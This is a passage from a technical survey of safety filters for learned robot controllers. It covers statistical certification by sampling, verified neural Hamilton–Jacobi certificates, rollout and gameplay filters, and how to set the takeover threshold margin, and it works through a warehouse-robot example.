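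Lin and Bansal derive the same condition from conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to bound a predictor's errors. The basic argument starts by ranking the N tested states by their smallest margin. A new state from the same distribution is equally likely to land in any of the N + 1 places in this ranking, and it can fail only if it lands in one of the lowest k + 1. Its probability of failure is therefore at most (k + 1)/(N + 1), averaged over all the samples the designer might have drawn. The binomial condition adds the confidence level for the sample the designer actually drew. Lin and Bansal also prove that split conformal prediction, the version they use, is in general a special case of scenario optimisation.

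For the three cars, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space, but raised the failure rate from 1 to 26 in 100,000. Whether the larger volume justifies the higher failure rate depends on where the failing states lie.

Lin and Bansal can also recover some volume without accepting more failures. They retrain the network to predict J, the margin that the existing fallback policy achieves, and penalise overestimates a thousand times more heavily than underestimates. The fallback policy does not change, but the network ranks states more accurately by how well the policy will perform from them. At a certified failure rate of 0.0001, the safe volume grew from 0.782 to 0.8 for the three cars and from 0.334 to 0.366 for the rocket. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, the original network yielded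 no certifiable safe set, while the retrained one yielded a safe volume of 0.19.

These volumes matter because a network that classifies almost nothing as safe could pass any test of this kind. Wang and colleagues therefore judge a learned safe set by its "calibrated safe set volume", the share of the state space still classified as safe once the threshold is high enough for the set to pass the test.

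Conformal prediction also suits networks trained by reinforcement learning. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses it to bound the gap between the learned value and the margin the learned policy achieves, and compares single networks with an ensemble of independently trained ones. An ensemble can reduce errors that differ between networks, but not errors they share, such as the optimism caused by discounting.

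### Testing a filter that infers intentions

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) extends the counting method to filters that learn about other people while operating. In the test case, a car meets someone crossing a highway, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider and may be heading for any of nine points. The filter keeps a probability for each hypothesis, updates it from what the person does, and ignores movements that fit only the improbable hypotheses, because guarding against every possible movement would leave the car very little freedom. These probabilities, called the belief, are part of the 18-variable state.

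This belief-space filter kept the car safe in 94.3 per cent of 1,000 simulated encounters with an adversarial person, and the car completed its task in 99.8 per cent. With a filter trained in the same way but without the belief, the figures were 77.7 and 37.6 per cent. The adversary had learned to deceive the car by moving ambiguously, so that the probabilities stayed nearly equal.

Hu then simulated 20,000 encounters of up to ten seconds each, with the takeover threshold at 0.1. The car failed in 438 of them, which gives a certified safety level of 97.34 per cent for β = 10⁻⁵. In 338 of the failures, the car had wrongly ruled out something the person went on to do. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the certified level only to 98.7 per cent, because a higher threshold removes states based on their learned value, regardless of how easily the car can misread the person there.

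A better remedy was to train a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict where the inference would be correct. When Hu sampled only from states that the classifier accepted, failures fell to 107 and the certified level rose to 99.21 per cent. The classifier rejected 4.67 per cent of the starts in a separate test. In those cases the car has to return control to its driver or use a more cautious filter, so the improvement comes from excluding the hardest encounters. Of the 107 remaining failures, 101 involved a wrong inference.

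### What the certified failure rate covers

The certified rate applies to a single run from a random start, but a learner may need the fallback policy thousands of times. If each takeover has an independent 0.001 chance of failure, the chance of at least one crash in 1,000 takeovers is 63 per cent. The rate also covers only the simulated period. In a ten-second test under the worst disturbance, the rippled network would pass from any start at 3 m/s and more than about 6.4 m from the wall, because the creeping robot would not reach the wall before the test ended.

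Lin and Bansal's simulations contain no disturbance, and both papers leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Simulating a disturbance requires a policy to choose it, and a weak policy can make a faulty filter look sound. For example, if the disturbance pushes the robot with an acceleration of only 0.2 m/s², the robot can stop from 3 m/s in 2.5 m, so the network that takes over at 2.7 m would pass every run at that speed.

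It is common to derive the opponent from the learned value function V, as Park and Tu did. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) gives a formula that sets each component of the disturbance to one of its limits, depending on the sign of the gradient of V. This is the worst disturbance if V is exact, but an error in a learned gradient can corrupt both the fallback policy and the opponent. In the speed range where the rippled network makes the robot accelerate, the formula makes the disturbance push the robot away from the wall.

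Hu trained the opponent separately and acknowledges that the guarantee holds only for that opponent's policy. In Hu's experience, a less aggressive opponent usually causes no more failures. This is plausible, but it is an experimental observation, and an equally aggressive opponent with different tactics might cause more. Hu's proof also assumes that the car's actions don't alter the distribution of encounters, which may be false if people react to the car. A designer can train further opponents against the finished filter. Any failure they cause within the disturbance bound is genuine, but if they cause none, a stronger opponent may still exist, and only a deterministic proof can rule that out.

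The distribution of start states may matter even more. The fallback policy can have a failure rate of 0.001 and still fail every time in a region that contains a thousandth of the sampled states. Suppose the robot's network overstates V by 0.3 m, but only at speeds above 2.95 m/s, and the designer samples uniformly from distances up to 10 m and speeds up to 3 m/s. The fallback policy then fails when started from about one in 1,800 of the states that the network classifies as safe. About 110 of 200,000 runs would fail, few enough to certify a rate below 0.001 at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶.

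If a task policy drives the robot at the wall at its top speed of 3 m/s, the filter takes over at 2.7 m on every approach, and the robot crashes at 0.95 m/s whenever the worst disturbance occurs. Raising the threshold until the failures stop would have worked better here. A batch of 13,809 runs would contain about eight failures, and eliminating them would typically raise the threshold to about 0.27 m and cut the impact speed to roughly 0.3 m/s. However, the robot would then brake 0.27 m earlier at every speed, including those at which the network was already correct.

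If the machine in operation starts from each region at most c times as often as the test did, its failure rate is at most c times the certified rate. For a learner that keeps returning to the edge of the safe set, c can be very large, because the filter takes over only in a thin layer of states that uniform sampling rarely hits. Training may also lead the learner back to states where the learned value is too high, if the filter lets it go faster or closer to hazards there and that earns more reward.

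Designers can reduce this mismatch by sampling near the takeover threshold, or by simulating the task policy and the filter together. Wang and colleagues describe the combined simulation as an option, and Hu uses it. Its result applies only to the task policy that was simulated, but a learner in training has a new policy after every update.

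## Proving a learned filter safe or checking it at run time

Random tests can miss a small region where the fallback policy fails, whereas a proof has to cover every state in the set it certifies. Proofs are hard to obtain for large systems, so some filters simulate the fallback policy from the machine's current state before allowing an action. Both approaches check the fallback policy, not the task policy, so they remain valid when the learner changes.

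### What a network must satisfy

A network can certify a safe set without solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation accurately, because only its sign matters. Suppose the controller acts at regular intervals, and let F(x, d) be the state one step after x if the fallback policy acts and the disturbance is d. The network V_θ certifies a safe set if, throughout the region the machine may visit,

V_θ(x) < 0 wherever l(x) < 0, and

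V_θ(F(x, d)) ≥ 0 wherever V_θ(x) ≥ 0, for every d within the disturbance bound.

The condition on l keeps failures out of the certified set. The condition on F means that the fallback policy can't leave the set in one step, and therefore can't ever leave it. At run time, the filter only has to check the sign of V_θ at the state the proposed action leads to. (The conditions cover only the instants at which the controller acts, so a fast machine with long steps might pass through a thin obstacle between them.)

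In a step of 0.1 seconds, full braking against the worst disturbance reduces the warehouse robot's closing speed by 0.15 m/s. If the network has learned p − 0.3w², it certifies the state 2.7 m from the wall at 3 m/s, where the function's value is zero. One step later the value is about −0.03 m, so the state is a counterexample. The function p − 0.4w² passes. At 3 m/s its value is zero at 3.6 m from the wall and rises by nearly 0.06 m in one step. However, it certifies only states at least 3.6 m away at that speed, although 3 m would be enough.

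### How a verifier checks every state

A verifier can check infinitely many states at once by bounding a network's output over a whole box of states. It passes the lowest and highest value of each input through the network layer by layer, which gives lower and upper limits on the output for every state in the box. If the upper limit on V_θ is negative, the box contains no certified state and there is nothing to prove. If the lower limits on the margin and on V_θ at the next state are both zero or more, the conditions hold throughout the box. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and checks each part, or finds a state that violates a condition.

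For p − 0.4w², the lower limit on the next value is 0.46 over the box with distances from 4 to 5 m and speeds from 2 to 3 m/s, so the box passes. With distances from 3 to 4 m, the limit is −0.54 because the calculation pairs the shortest distance with the highest speed, and the verifier has to split the box. Near the edge of the certified set, boxes have to shrink to about 2 cm by 1 cm/s before they pass. The true value function, V = p − w²/3, would never pass this test, however small the boxes, because its value doesn't rise under the worst disturbance. A certificate therefore has to be somewhat more cautious than V to be easy to verify.

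The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of state variables. If each variable needs 100 slices, the edge of a set crosses roughly 100 boxes with two variables and roughly 10 billion with six. Exact verifiers for ReLU networks avoid a uniform division into boxes by assigning each unit a yes-or-no variable for whether its weighted sum is positive. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear and easy to check. This turns verification into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), for which good solvers exist, but in the worst case each additional unit doubles the number of combinations to check.

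### Training until the proof succeeds

A network that fails verification can be retrained on the counterexamples. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, 2024) describes a program that does this and produced verified networks for all nine tasks in the Cersyve-9 benchmark. The program first trains a deliberately cautious network, then searches for violations by following the network's gradient, retrains on those it finds, and occasionally calls the exact verifier.

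Gradient search explores only near its starting points, so it can miss a group of violations, and the program then starts the slow verifier too early. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, replace this search with a map of the violations. They label random states according to whether the current network violates a condition there, and fit an ensemble of randomised decision trees to the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the boxes they consistently mark as violations should cover a chosen share of the violating volume, such as 95 per cent. The program draws new states from these boxes, checks each one exactly, and trains on the confirmed violations. After a set number of rounds without a violation, it calls the MILP verifier, which either certifies the network or returns a violating state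 that the sampling missed. The map only guides training, so errors in it can't invalidate the final proof.

Clement and colleagues tested their method on four Cersyve systems and a new one, RoboRacer, a one-tenth-scale model car. The table gives averages over three training runs. The certified share is the percentage of safe states that the network certifies. A state counts as safe if the fallback policy avoids failure for 100 simulated steps.

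| System | State variables | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, mapped violations | Minutes, gradient search | Minutes, mapped violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 | 2 |
| Unicycle with an obstacle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 | 21 |
| RoboRacer | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 150 | 29 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 | 33 |
| Three-jointed arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 | 29 |

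Most of the improvement is in speed. The certified set grew substantially only for the arm, and it shrank slightly for the cart because boxes poorly describe the curved edge of the cart's violating region. The map also outperformed uniform random sampling on the arm, producing a certificate after about 2,100 rounds of training, while random sampling failed to produce one within 5,000.

The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Clement and colleagues also verified networks with 64 units per layer, but only for the pendulum. Six state variables is about the limit for grid solvers too, so these results don't yet extend verified filters to machines that grid solvers can't handle.

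### The assumptions behind the certificate

For each system, Clement and colleagues fix the fallback policy before training. They use a linear–quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that corrects deviations from a target in proportion to their size, and limit its commands to what the actuators can deliver. The certified share counts only states from which this policy can keep the system safe. Without a disturbance, the warehouse robot can stop from 3 m/s in 2.25 m by braking at 2 m/s², but it would need 3.75 m if its fallback policy braked at 1.2 m/s². A network could certify every state from which the weaker policy keeps the robot safe and still block much of what the robot could safely do.

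The proof also covers only a model of the machine. Before verification, a ReLU network learns to predict the next state under the fallback policy, and the verifier checks V_θ against these predictions. The guarantee holds only if the predictions are exact throughout the certified set, and it doesn't account for disturbances. Clement and colleagues suggest allowing for prediction errors by adding a margin to the condition on the next state. For the warehouse robot at 3 m/s, errors of 1 cm in distance and 1 cm/s in speed would change p − 0.4w² by about 3.4 cm. This is less than the nearly 6 cm that p − 0.4w² gains per step at the edge, so the certificate would still hold.

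The RoboRacer tests used a car that doesn't match its verified model. The four state variables are the car's sideways and heading errors and the free space to its left and right, and the model treats the free space as constant. In a realistic simulator, with random obstacles and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, a path-following controller collided in all five runs, and the LQR fallback policy alone collided in four. With the filter, the car completed all five runs without a collision. The filter intervened in 58 per cent of steps on average.

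If the car had started in the certified set and behaved like the model, the fallback policy could not have collided. Clement and colleagues added an emergency brake for states outside the certified set, and the reported intervention rate doesn't separate braking from LQR steering. The clean record is therefore evidence for the whole system, including a brake that the proof doesn't cover. A physical car using the same certificate also drove around six obstacles on an unfamiliar track.

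### Proving a bound on the learned value's error

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, prove how far a learned function can be from the true one. They avoid the optimism that discounting causes when V is the smallest margin. Their running cost h is zero outside a target set and negative inside it, and the value is

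W(x) = the lowest achievable total of e^(−λs)·h(x(s)) over time s,

where λ is the discount rate. Discounting makes the total smaller but cannot change its sign, so W is negative exactly where the system can reach the target. If the target is the failure set, a negative value means danger.

Their error bound follows from the fact that if W solves the discounted equation, W + ε violates it by exactly λε everywhere. If a learned function never violates the equation by more than r, and its starting values are accurate enough, its error is at most r/λ. A similar bound applies to the step-by-step updates of reinforcement learning. If one update changes the learned function by at most ς at any state, the error is at most ς/(1 − γ). With the per-step discount factor of 0.951 that Solanki and colleagues used in training, the error can be as large as about 0.2 when an update changes the function by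 0.01. With γ = 0.9999, it could be as large as 100. Raising γ makes the discounted safety value less optimistic but also makes this kind of bound much weaker.

Solanki and colleagues demonstrated the method on a point with a position and a speed, whose acceleration can be anything between −1 and 1. They trained a network with two layers of 40 sine units, converted it into an explicit formula, and used the solver dReal to search for any state where the violation exceeds 0.1. It found none for positions and speeds between −2.5 and 2.5, to within a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁸. An earlier paper, *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025), derived error bounds for networks trained on the equation itself, as in DeepReach.

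With λ = 1, the certified error is 0.1, which is large for a function whose true values lie between −0.5 and 0. Even if the network were perfectly accurate, a value below −0.1 would identify only states that can reach the target within about 1.6 seconds. For the time-independent problem in the experiment, the theory also requires checking the values at the boundary of the region, but Solanki and colleagues report only the bound on the violation.

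The method has a more serious limitation for safety. The theorem rules out reaching the target only from states where the network's value is above ε. W is never positive, so a network within ε of W never exceeds ε, and no state can pass this test however accurate the network is. With the failure set as the target, the method can prove that a state is dangerous but not that it is safe. It is more useful for proving that a machine can reach a goal. The experiment is a problem of this kind, since its only input steers the point towards the target and no disturbance opposes it.

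### Checking each action by simulation

The filter does not need a large set certified in advance if it can check the present state quickly enough. In a rollout check, a computer simulates the proposed action for one step and the fallback policy after that. The filter allows the action only if the simulated machine reaches a known safe state without failing on the way. For the warehouse robot, a known safe state could be standing still, and for a walking robot, it could be a stable stance that a simple controller can hold. If the proposed action fails the check, the filter uses the fallback policy, which already passed as part of the check on the last permitted action.

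Suppose the warehouse robot is 3.2 m from the wall and moving toward it at 3 m/s, and the simulation includes the worst disturbance. If the learner proposes coasting for 0.1 seconds, the robot will be 2.90 m from the wall and need 3.10 m to stop, so the filter rejects the action. Braking at 1 m/s² for the same 0.1 seconds would leave the robot about 2 mm more than it needs to stop, so the filter would allow it.

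This check tests the fallback policy that the machine will use. In the previous section, the robot crept into the wall at 0.42 m/s under the rippled network's policy. In a rollout check, that policy would never stop the simulated robot from speeds above about 0.38 m/s. The filter would therefore keep the robot below that speed, so the network's error would make the robot slow but no longer cause a crash.

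A short simulation must end in a known safe state. If the filter only checked for collisions over the next second, it would accept a robot too close to the wall to stop, as would a grid solver stopped after one second. If the robot also has to come to rest within that second, the filter keeps it below about 1.5 m/s. Shortening the simulation then restricts the robot more without making it less safe. The final state must also be one where the machine can stay safe. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot had to jump a 25 cm gap. A filter that only required it to reach the far side without failing often got it across, but left it vulnerable to falling as it landed. A filter that also required it to remain safe afterwards had a much higher success rate.

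One simulation covers only one sequence of disturbances. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac cover all of them by simulating the fallback policy and computing a tube of states around its path that contains every path the bounded disturbance could produce. The filter allows the action only if the whole tube, widened by the size of the vehicle, is free of collisions. Under full braking from 3 m/s, the warehouse robot stops between 1.8 and 3 m further on, depending on the disturbance, so the wall must be beyond the 3 m point.

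For more complicated machines, the computed tube is usually wider than necessary, and it widens along the path. Hsu and colleagues' filter for a simulated car intervened five times as often as the least-restrictive grid filter. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) presents two related checks for systems with disturbances, which certify a neighbourhood of the current state. One uses a limit on how quickly the dynamics change with the state, and the other solves an optimisation problem. Designers can also run these checks in advance over a larger set of states.

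### Gameplay filters

Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, dropped the tube so that a rollout check could handle a walking robot. They train a fallback policy and an adversary together in a simulator, much as in ISAACS, but the fallback policy must reach a stable stance. While the real robot walks, its computer repeatedly simulates a match in which the task policy acts for one step, the fallback policy then takes over, and the adversary pushes throughout. If the fallback policy wins, the task policy keeps control. Simulating a match can take longer than one control step, so in practice the filter decides for several steps at a time and allows for the delay.

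The simulated robot has 36 state variables and 12 controls. In training, the adversary could push its body with a force of 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg object, and the robot failed if any part other than a foot touched the ground. Nguyen and colleagues then pulled a real robot, the Ghost Robotics S40, with a rope while it walked to a goal. For comparison, they also tested the task policy without a filter, and a filter that relied only on the learned value.

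| Test on the S40 | Gameplay filter | Learned value alone | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fall, rope pulls | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Runs without a fall, uneven ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Seconds to the goal, uneven ground | 41 | 34 | 16 |

In the gameplay filter's three failed runs, the peak force was at least 52.7 newtons, slightly more than the bound. The filter had not been trained on uneven ground, but the robot crossed it every time with the filter on, taking more than twice as long as without a filter. On another robot, the Unitree Go2, the filter prevented falls in all five runs with pulls within the bound and in eight of ten runs overall, only one more than the manufacturer's own walking controller. Nguyen and colleagues warn against detailed comparisons because they could not repeat the pulls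 exactly.

Training against an adversary seems to have made the fallback policy more robust. In separate pulling tests on the S40, it withstood 100 to 150 newtons, depending on the direction, while a policy trained with random disturbances withstood only 43 to 72. Random disturbances seldom combine in the most damaging way, and the chance that they do falls exponentially as the number of disturbance variables grows.

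Nguyen and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated match. Even with matches of only ten steps, the robot never fell in their simulations, though the filter intervened more often. With short matches, a version of the filter that did not require the match to end in a stable stance led to more falls than the task policy alone.

### One simulated opponent

Nguyen and colleagues rely on the principle that a policy that beats the worst opponent beats every other opponent. But training might not find the worst opponent. Even the opponent from an exact solution of the safety game is only the worst for a controller that plays perfectly. Suppose the warehouse robot's learned fallback policy wrongly accelerates when the robot is slow and still far from the wall. If the simulated opponent always pushes towards the wall, the braking robot may never reach such a state, so the simulation won't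 reveal the fault. A slope that slows the robot early could bring it into that state and trigger the fault.

To look for such weaknesses, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished controller and simulated 1,000 runs per pairing. The gameplay filter kept the robot from falling in 84 per cent of runs with random disturbances, 35 to 45 per cent against adversaries trained on other controllers, and 3 per cent against the adversary trained on the filter itself. The value-only filter kept it from falling in 44 per cent of runs against the adversary trained on that filter and 10 per cent against the one trained on the gameplay filter. The main problem was that the gameplay filter tested its fallback policy against a built-in adversary, and predicted that the policy would keep the robot safe in cases where another adversary could make it fall. Some of the starting states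 may also have been impossible to save against the strongest disturbances.

An adversary that can study the finished filter is much harder to withstand than a gust of wind or a person with a rope, but the result still rules out claiming that the filter is safe against every push within the bound. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their training has no strong convergence guarantee, and they advise against relying on the filter alone in a system whose failure would be unacceptable.

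Better training may narrow this gap. *MAGICS* (2024) introduces an adversarial training method with a convergence proof, and reports that it made four-legged robots more robust than the previous best neural method did. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies it to a game between robots with 62 observed quantities and 12 controls. However, the proof only shows convergence to a local solution, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy slightly, so a very different adversary might still win.

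### Comparing the methods

The table compares the main methods by what they establish and what they cost.

| Method | What it establishes | Most state variables | Work at run time | Loss of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified network (Clement and colleagues) | Permanent safety in an exact model without disturbances | 6 | One step of the model and one evaluation of the network | Excludes 3 to 55% of the states the fallback policy can save |
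| Simulation with a tube (Hsu and colleagues) | No failure under any disturbance within the bound, if the model is right | 5 | A simulation and a tube around it | Five times as many interventions as a grid filter |
| Simulation against a learned adversary (Nguyen and colleagues) | A win in one simulated match | 36 | One simulation per decision | Interventions in 17 to 19% of steps on the S40 |

The losses of freedom can't be compared directly because the machines and tasks differ, but guarantees tend to weaken as the number of state variables rises. A system as small as the warehouse robot has little need for a learned adversary, because a grid solver or verifier can cover every disturbance. A walking robot has too many state variables for either, so its designers can combine a gameplay filter with sampling tests that estimate how often the filter fails.

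A verified network is the fastest at run time, but its certificate applies only to the model and fallback policy used in verification. If a heavier payload changes the dynamics, the designer has to repeat the training and verification. In Clement and colleagues' experiments, this took an average of 2 to 33 minutes, depending on the system. A rollout check can include the new payload in its next simulation, although the learned policies may perform less well with it.

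## Setting the takeover rule and its margin

Once a designer has a safety value function and a fallback policy, they still have to choose what the filter compares with a threshold and how high to set that threshold. The filter can evaluate either the machine's current state or the action the learner proposes. In both cases, a threshold of zero is rarely safe on a real machine.

### Judging the state or the proposed action

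The basic takeover rule is state-based. It compares V(x) with the takeover threshold ε, whatever the learner proposes. An action-based rule tests where the proposed action leads. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, state it for a system with disturbances. The filter passes the task policy's action if

min over d of V(x′) ≥ 0,

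where x′ is the state one control step later, after the proposed action and the disturbance d.

Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 3 m/s and its controller acts every 0.1 seconds. Under the worst disturbance, one step of full acceleration towards the wall lowers V by 0.83 m. Coasting lowers it by 0.40 m, braking at 1 m/s² by 0.20 m, and full braking not at all. The action-based rule therefore allows full acceleration when V is at least 0.83 m, coasting when it is at least 0.40 m, and braking at 1 m/s² when it is at least 0.20 m. A state-based rule has to allow for any action the learner might take next, so it must impose full braking whenever V is below 0.83 m, even if the learner would only have coasted.

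In exchange for this freedom, an action-based rule needs a model that is accurate over one step, and it has to find the worst disturbance for each proposal before the action is due. A learned state–action value can replace the model. Oh and colleagues define

Q(x, u, d) = min{ l(x), V(x′) },

and prove that, inside the safe set, testing the lowest Q over all disturbances is equivalent to testing V at the next state. At run time the filter then needs no equations of motion. It still needs the worst d, and searching for it at every step is too slow when the disturbance has many components. Oh and colleagues train another network to supply it. An adversary trained only against the fallback policy might choose badly when the learner proposes something else, so they train this network on actions from many controllers, saved at different stages of several training runs. Their guarantee covers only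 disturbance policies close to the one the network has learned.

A learned Q describes the effect of holding an action for one step of the length used in training, so it doesn't apply to a slower controller. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) notes that Q fails the formal definition of a safety filter if training used discounting.

### Why takeover at zero is too late

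The state-based rule with ε = 0 is correct only in continuous time. A digital controller reads the state at intervals and holds its command in between. *Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems through Reachability* (Mitchell, Chen and Oishi, 2012) points out that the usual Hamilton–Jacobi algorithms assume continuous feedback and inputs that can change instantly.

If V is 1 mm when the controller reads the state, the rule passes full acceleration. At the next reading, 0.1 seconds later, V may be −0.83 m. The fallback policy then brakes as hard as it can, but under the worst disturbance the robot hits the wall at about 1.6 m/s. With a reading every 0.01 seconds, V falls by only 0.08 m and the impact speed is about 0.5 m/s. In general, s seconds of the worst action and disturbance from closing speed w lower V by

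D(s) = (8/3)·w·s + (10/3)·s²,

so faster sampling shrinks the loss but never removes it.

The blimp of Borquez and colleagues clipped its obstacles because the filter switched late, which was partly a loss of this kind. A gentler filter with the same switching condition clipped them too. In their simulation of a rocket landing, the rocket ended slightly outside the pad even with a time step of half a millisecond, but reached it when the filter switched 0.1 before the boundary. They attribute the miss to the time step, though the rocket's value function came from a neural network, whose errors may have contributed.

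Borquez and colleagues then used a positive threshold on a Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot, which drove at 0.3 m/s among obstacles that its task policy did not account for. With ε = 0.05 the filter kept it safe. If V is in metres, as for the blimp, this margin is two and a half cells of the 2 cm grid, or a sixth of a second of straight driving. The robot's model contained no disturbance and the state measurements were assumed to be perfect, so ε had to cover any disturbance or measurement error. They do not derive this value of ε, and they leave a thorough analysis of the time step to future work. A small margin was enough for this slow robot, but a designer with a faster machine needs to calculate the margin.

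### Adding up the margin

Suppose the filter reads the state every Δ seconds and a new command takes τ seconds to act on the wheels. If the state just passes the test, the next test comes Δ later, and the brakes engage τ after that. The worst action may therefore persist for Δ + τ. The filter may also believe that V is higher than it is, because the state estimate is wrong or because the value function is. The threshold has to cover all of this:

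ε ≥ D(Δ + τ) + e_x + e_V.

Here e_x is the largest overestimate of V that an error in the estimated state can cause, and e_V is the largest overestimate by the value function itself. If a reading is above this threshold, the true V is above D(Δ + τ), so V is still positive when the fallback policy begins to act.

The table applies the formula to the warehouse robot at 3 m/s, assuming the position estimate may be wrong by 2 cm and the speed estimate by 0.05 m/s. The speed error matters more, because underestimating the speed by that much makes V look 0.10 m too high. The value error is 0.3 m, the amount by which the network that learned p − 0.3w² overestimates V.

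| Source of error | Reading every 0.1 s | Reading every 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.83 m | 0.08 m |
| Actuation delay of 0.05 s | 0.44 m | 0.41 m |
| State estimate | 0.12 m | 0.12 m |
| Value function | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Threshold ε | 1.69 m | 0.91 m |

Sampling faster than 100 readings a second could reduce the margin by at most another 8 cm, so quicker actuators or a better-trained network would help more. An action-based rule can predict V through both the step and a known delay, which removes the top two rows. It then needs a threshold of a little over 0.4 m at this speed, plus an allowance for errors in its one-step model.

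For a system without a formula for D, the designer can multiply Δ + τ by the fastest rate at which V can fall under any permitted action and disturbance. Such general bounds may be very loose. According to *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022), margins for sampling often contain exponentials of the constants that bound how fast the dynamics change, and therefore require exceptionally high sampling rates. Adding the rows is also pessimistic because it assumes that every error takes its worst value at once. *Reach-avoid Analysis for Sampled-data Systems with Measurement Uncertainties* (2023) instead analyses sampling and measurement errors together, for a given feedback controller.

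The calculation requires a V with physical units. Sue and colleagues learn a sum of discounted rewards, so they can't convert a delay in seconds or an error in metres directly into a threshold and have to find it by trial. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* describes a filter for a robot hand that combines a margin ε with a pessimistic estimate of the learned value. This estimate is the conditional value at risk, an average over the worst part of a range of predicted values.

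An action-based filter with a threshold of zero can fail because of value errors alone. Oh and colleagues tested one on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, while a learned adversary pushed its body with up to 50 newtons of force. The robot stayed safe in 38 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 16 per cent without a filter. They blame the failures on errors in the learned networks, made worse by the filter intervening so late. They report no trials of this filter with a higher threshold, so it's unclear how many of the failures a margin would have prevented.

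### What a larger threshold costs

In the exact game, raising the threshold by ε has the same effect as moving the wall ε closer. With ε = 1.69 m, a robot moving at 3 m/s has to start braking 4.69 m from the wall instead of 3 m. The effect at low speed may be worse. A stationary robot 1.5 m from the wall has V = 1.5, below the threshold, so the task policy could never load a shelf against that wall.

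Most of this loss comes from using the figure for 3 m/s at every speed. At 0.2 m/s, the same four errors add up to only about 0.18 m, and a threshold that varies with speed would let the robot creep to within about 20 cm of the wall. To set such a threshold, the designer has to know how each error, including the network's, depends on the state. A single constant is easier to justify but has to cover the worst state the machine can reach.

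### Whether the fallback policy can hold the level

A filter with a positive threshold takes over at V = ε. In the exact game, with exact measurements and no delay, the fallback policy can then keep V at or above ε forever. This is because subtracting ε from the margin function everywhere lowers every trajectory's smallest margin by ε, so the new value function is V − ε and its safe set is the set of states with V ≥ ε. The gradient is unchanged, so the fallback policy is too. Delays and errors can lower V below ε, but it stays at or above zero if ε is large enough.

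With a learned value function, this argument fails because the function may not solve the game. Suppose the fallback policy for the network that learned p − 0.3w² takes over at a learned value of 0.5 m and a speed of 3 m/s. Under the worst disturbance, the learned value falls below this threshold to 0.2 m as the robot brakes, but the robot still stops 20 cm from the wall because the threshold exceeds the network's error of 0.3 m. No threshold helps the rippled network from the earlier section on sampling, because its fallback policy lets the robot creep through every level of the learned value until it reaches the wall.

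The designer therefore has to test the chosen level together with the learned fallback policy. Lin and Bansal's sampling method does this, and its threshold can replace e_V in the sum. However, their simulations begin when the fallback policy takes over, so the designer still has to add D(Δ + τ) to cover the time before the takeover.

Sampling can also weaken a fallback policy derived from an exact V, because the policy has to hold each action until the next reading. Holding the action makes no difference to the warehouse robot, which brakes at a constant rate until it stops. A car that swerves round a post may need to change its steering continuously, so V can fall slightly in every step. The threshold has to cover the total fall over the manoeuvre, not just the fall in one step.

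If that total is hard to bound, the designer can compute a safe set for the digital controller directly. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) redefines the safe set for a backup controller that holds its command between readings. Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues (2013) offer two algorithms for sampled control. One handles nonlinear dynamics but scales poorly with the number of state variables. The other represents sets with ellipsoids and scales well, but it requires linear dynamics.

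### Returning control to the task policy

Under the state-based rule, the task policy regains control at the first reading with V above ε. Suppose the robot is on level ground with an exact V, no actuation delay, a reading every 0.1 seconds and ε = 0.83 m. At 3 m/s, with V just above the threshold, the task policy accelerates fully for one step and V drops by 0.72 m. The fallback policy then needs ten steps of full braking to bring V back above the threshold, slowing the robot from 3.2 to 1.2 m/s. If V had dropped by only a few centimetres, one step of braking would have been enough, and the filter could chatter. Some designers therefore use hysteresis, in which the fallback policy keeps control until V reaches a second, higher level.

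Under the worst disturbance, braking only keeps V constant, so the robot may come to rest with V still below ε. The fallback formula rates all actions equally when the robot is stationary. If the designer has chosen to keep the robot in place in this case, V never rises and the task policy never regains control. The fallback policy should instead back the robot away from the wall until V exceeds ε.

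An action-based rule has no separate condition for returning control, because the filter tests a new proposal at every step and the task policy acts again as soon as one passes. But if ε is positive, a stationary robot can get stuck under this rule too. Reversing for one step may be safe but still leave V below the threshold, so the filter would reject it. If none of up to 200 sampled alternatives has a Q-value above ε, Tabbara and colleagues' filter applies the actor's average action.

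## Chattering and the filters that reduce it

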